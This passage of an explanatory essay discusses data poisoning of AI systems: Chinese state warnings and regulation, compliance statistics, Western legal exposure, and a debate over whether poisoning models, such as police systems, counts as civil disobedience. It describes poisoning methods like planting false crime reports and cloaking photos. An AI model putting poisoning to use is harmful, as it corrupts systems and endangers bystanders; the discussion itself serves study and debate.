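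A second warning, on 21 April 2026, focused on the trade that CCTV had exposed. Wang (2026), in *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”*, reports the ministry's view that hostile foreign forces could use the same services to spread political rumours. The ministry told AI operators to check where their data come from and make the data traceable. Traceable data help an operator remove poison without discarding everything else, but also help it find the person responsible.

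These warnings are weak evidence that attacks on state systems are common. The Jamestown Foundation's *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness* describes the ministry's WeChat posts as part of a public education effort. Neither warning identifies a poisoned government system.

Chinese regulators have mostly put new duties on companies. A four-month campaign that began in April 2026 included checks on the security of training datasets, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) lists data poisoning among the campaign's targets. Since 15 July, companies that run AI companions have had to clean their training data, routinely inspect it and guard against tampering, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction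 Services* (2026) explains. Fines for serious violations, or for refusing to correct a problem, usually range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

Compliance is poor so far. On 6 December 2026, China's cybersecurity police announced that more than 60% of the AI companies they had inspected that year had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data (Faisal, 2026, *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms*). The police did not say how many companies they had inspected. The figure includes many kinds of fault, so it doesn't show how much of the data was poisoned. It also doesn't cover the systems that the police themselves run.

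There seem to be no documented prosecutions for poisoning a coercive system. In the first half of 2026, Chinese police dealt with more than 190 people for using AI to create online rumours, but they were trying to mislead human readers. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) describes 14 cases of false claims, some involving fake videos of car crashes. Most of the people involved received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges. The cases show that China can punish false posts without a special law on poisoning.

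Western law is less settled. *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026), an essay by Tanner and colleagues that Stuff republished from The Conversation, explains that the EU's AI Act requires measures to prevent and detect poisoning. How the law treats individuals who poison data is less clear. They would probably breach an AI company's terms of service, and American or British computer misuse laws might apply.

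Whether poisoning is a crime may depend largely on what counts as unauthorised. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who transmit information in order to damage a computer without authorisation, and it treats harm to the integrity of data as damage. A prosecutor could argue that poisoning fits this description. A defendant could reply that anyone may post on a public website, and that the operator chose to copy the post. False crime reports are easier to prosecute, because making one is generally an offence whether or not a model trains on it.

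### The dispute over civil disobedience

Tanner and colleagues argue that poisoning can be ethical civil disobedience when AI companies, with the state's approval, violate people's rights, such as those to privacy and safe work. They compare it with Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat and with sabotage by workers, such as hotel staff who put salt in sugar bowls. They also quote the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system".

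Secrecy is a problem for the argument that poisoning is civil disobedience. Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public act and expected those who commit it to accept the legal consequences. Rosa Parks broke the segregation rule openly and went to court for it. Poisoners can announce a campaign, but if they reveal which records are false, the operator will delete those records.

Rawls, however, was writing about nearly just societies, where public protest can appeal to the majority's sense of justice. In a police state, openly admitting to poisoning may achieve nothing except a prison sentence. Secret poisoning there is more like underground resistance, and people can defend it as that without calling it civil disobedience.

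Harm to bystanders is harder to excuse. Parks took the risk of her protest herself, whereas the salt at the hotel went to guests. Tanner and colleagues concede that people trust AI too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist. TechRadar makes a similar objection to campaigns against widely used chatbots, warning of "a huge risk of collateral damage". A model that only the police use has fewer innocent users, but its mistakes can still affect innocent people, for example when false reports move patrols into another neighbourhood.

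States and criminals use the same methods as resisters. Monash University and the Australian Federal Police developed Silverer, a tool that lets people alter their photos so that others can't use them in deepfakes. Companies pay for false product reviews, and one provider told CCTV that businesses poison AI while hoping their competitors won't. This doesn't make every use equally wrong, just as fraudsters' use of false names doesn't make it wrong for a dissident to use one. But a government that wants an AI system to treat a minority as dangerous can also use any technique that resisters publish.

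The moral case for poisoning is stronger when people alter only data about themselves, such as their own photos, to escape a system they never agreed to. Someone who invents a crime in another neighbourhood puts its residents at risk without their consent. Even altered photos can affect other people. For example, a police search for a Fawkes user may lead to someone else.
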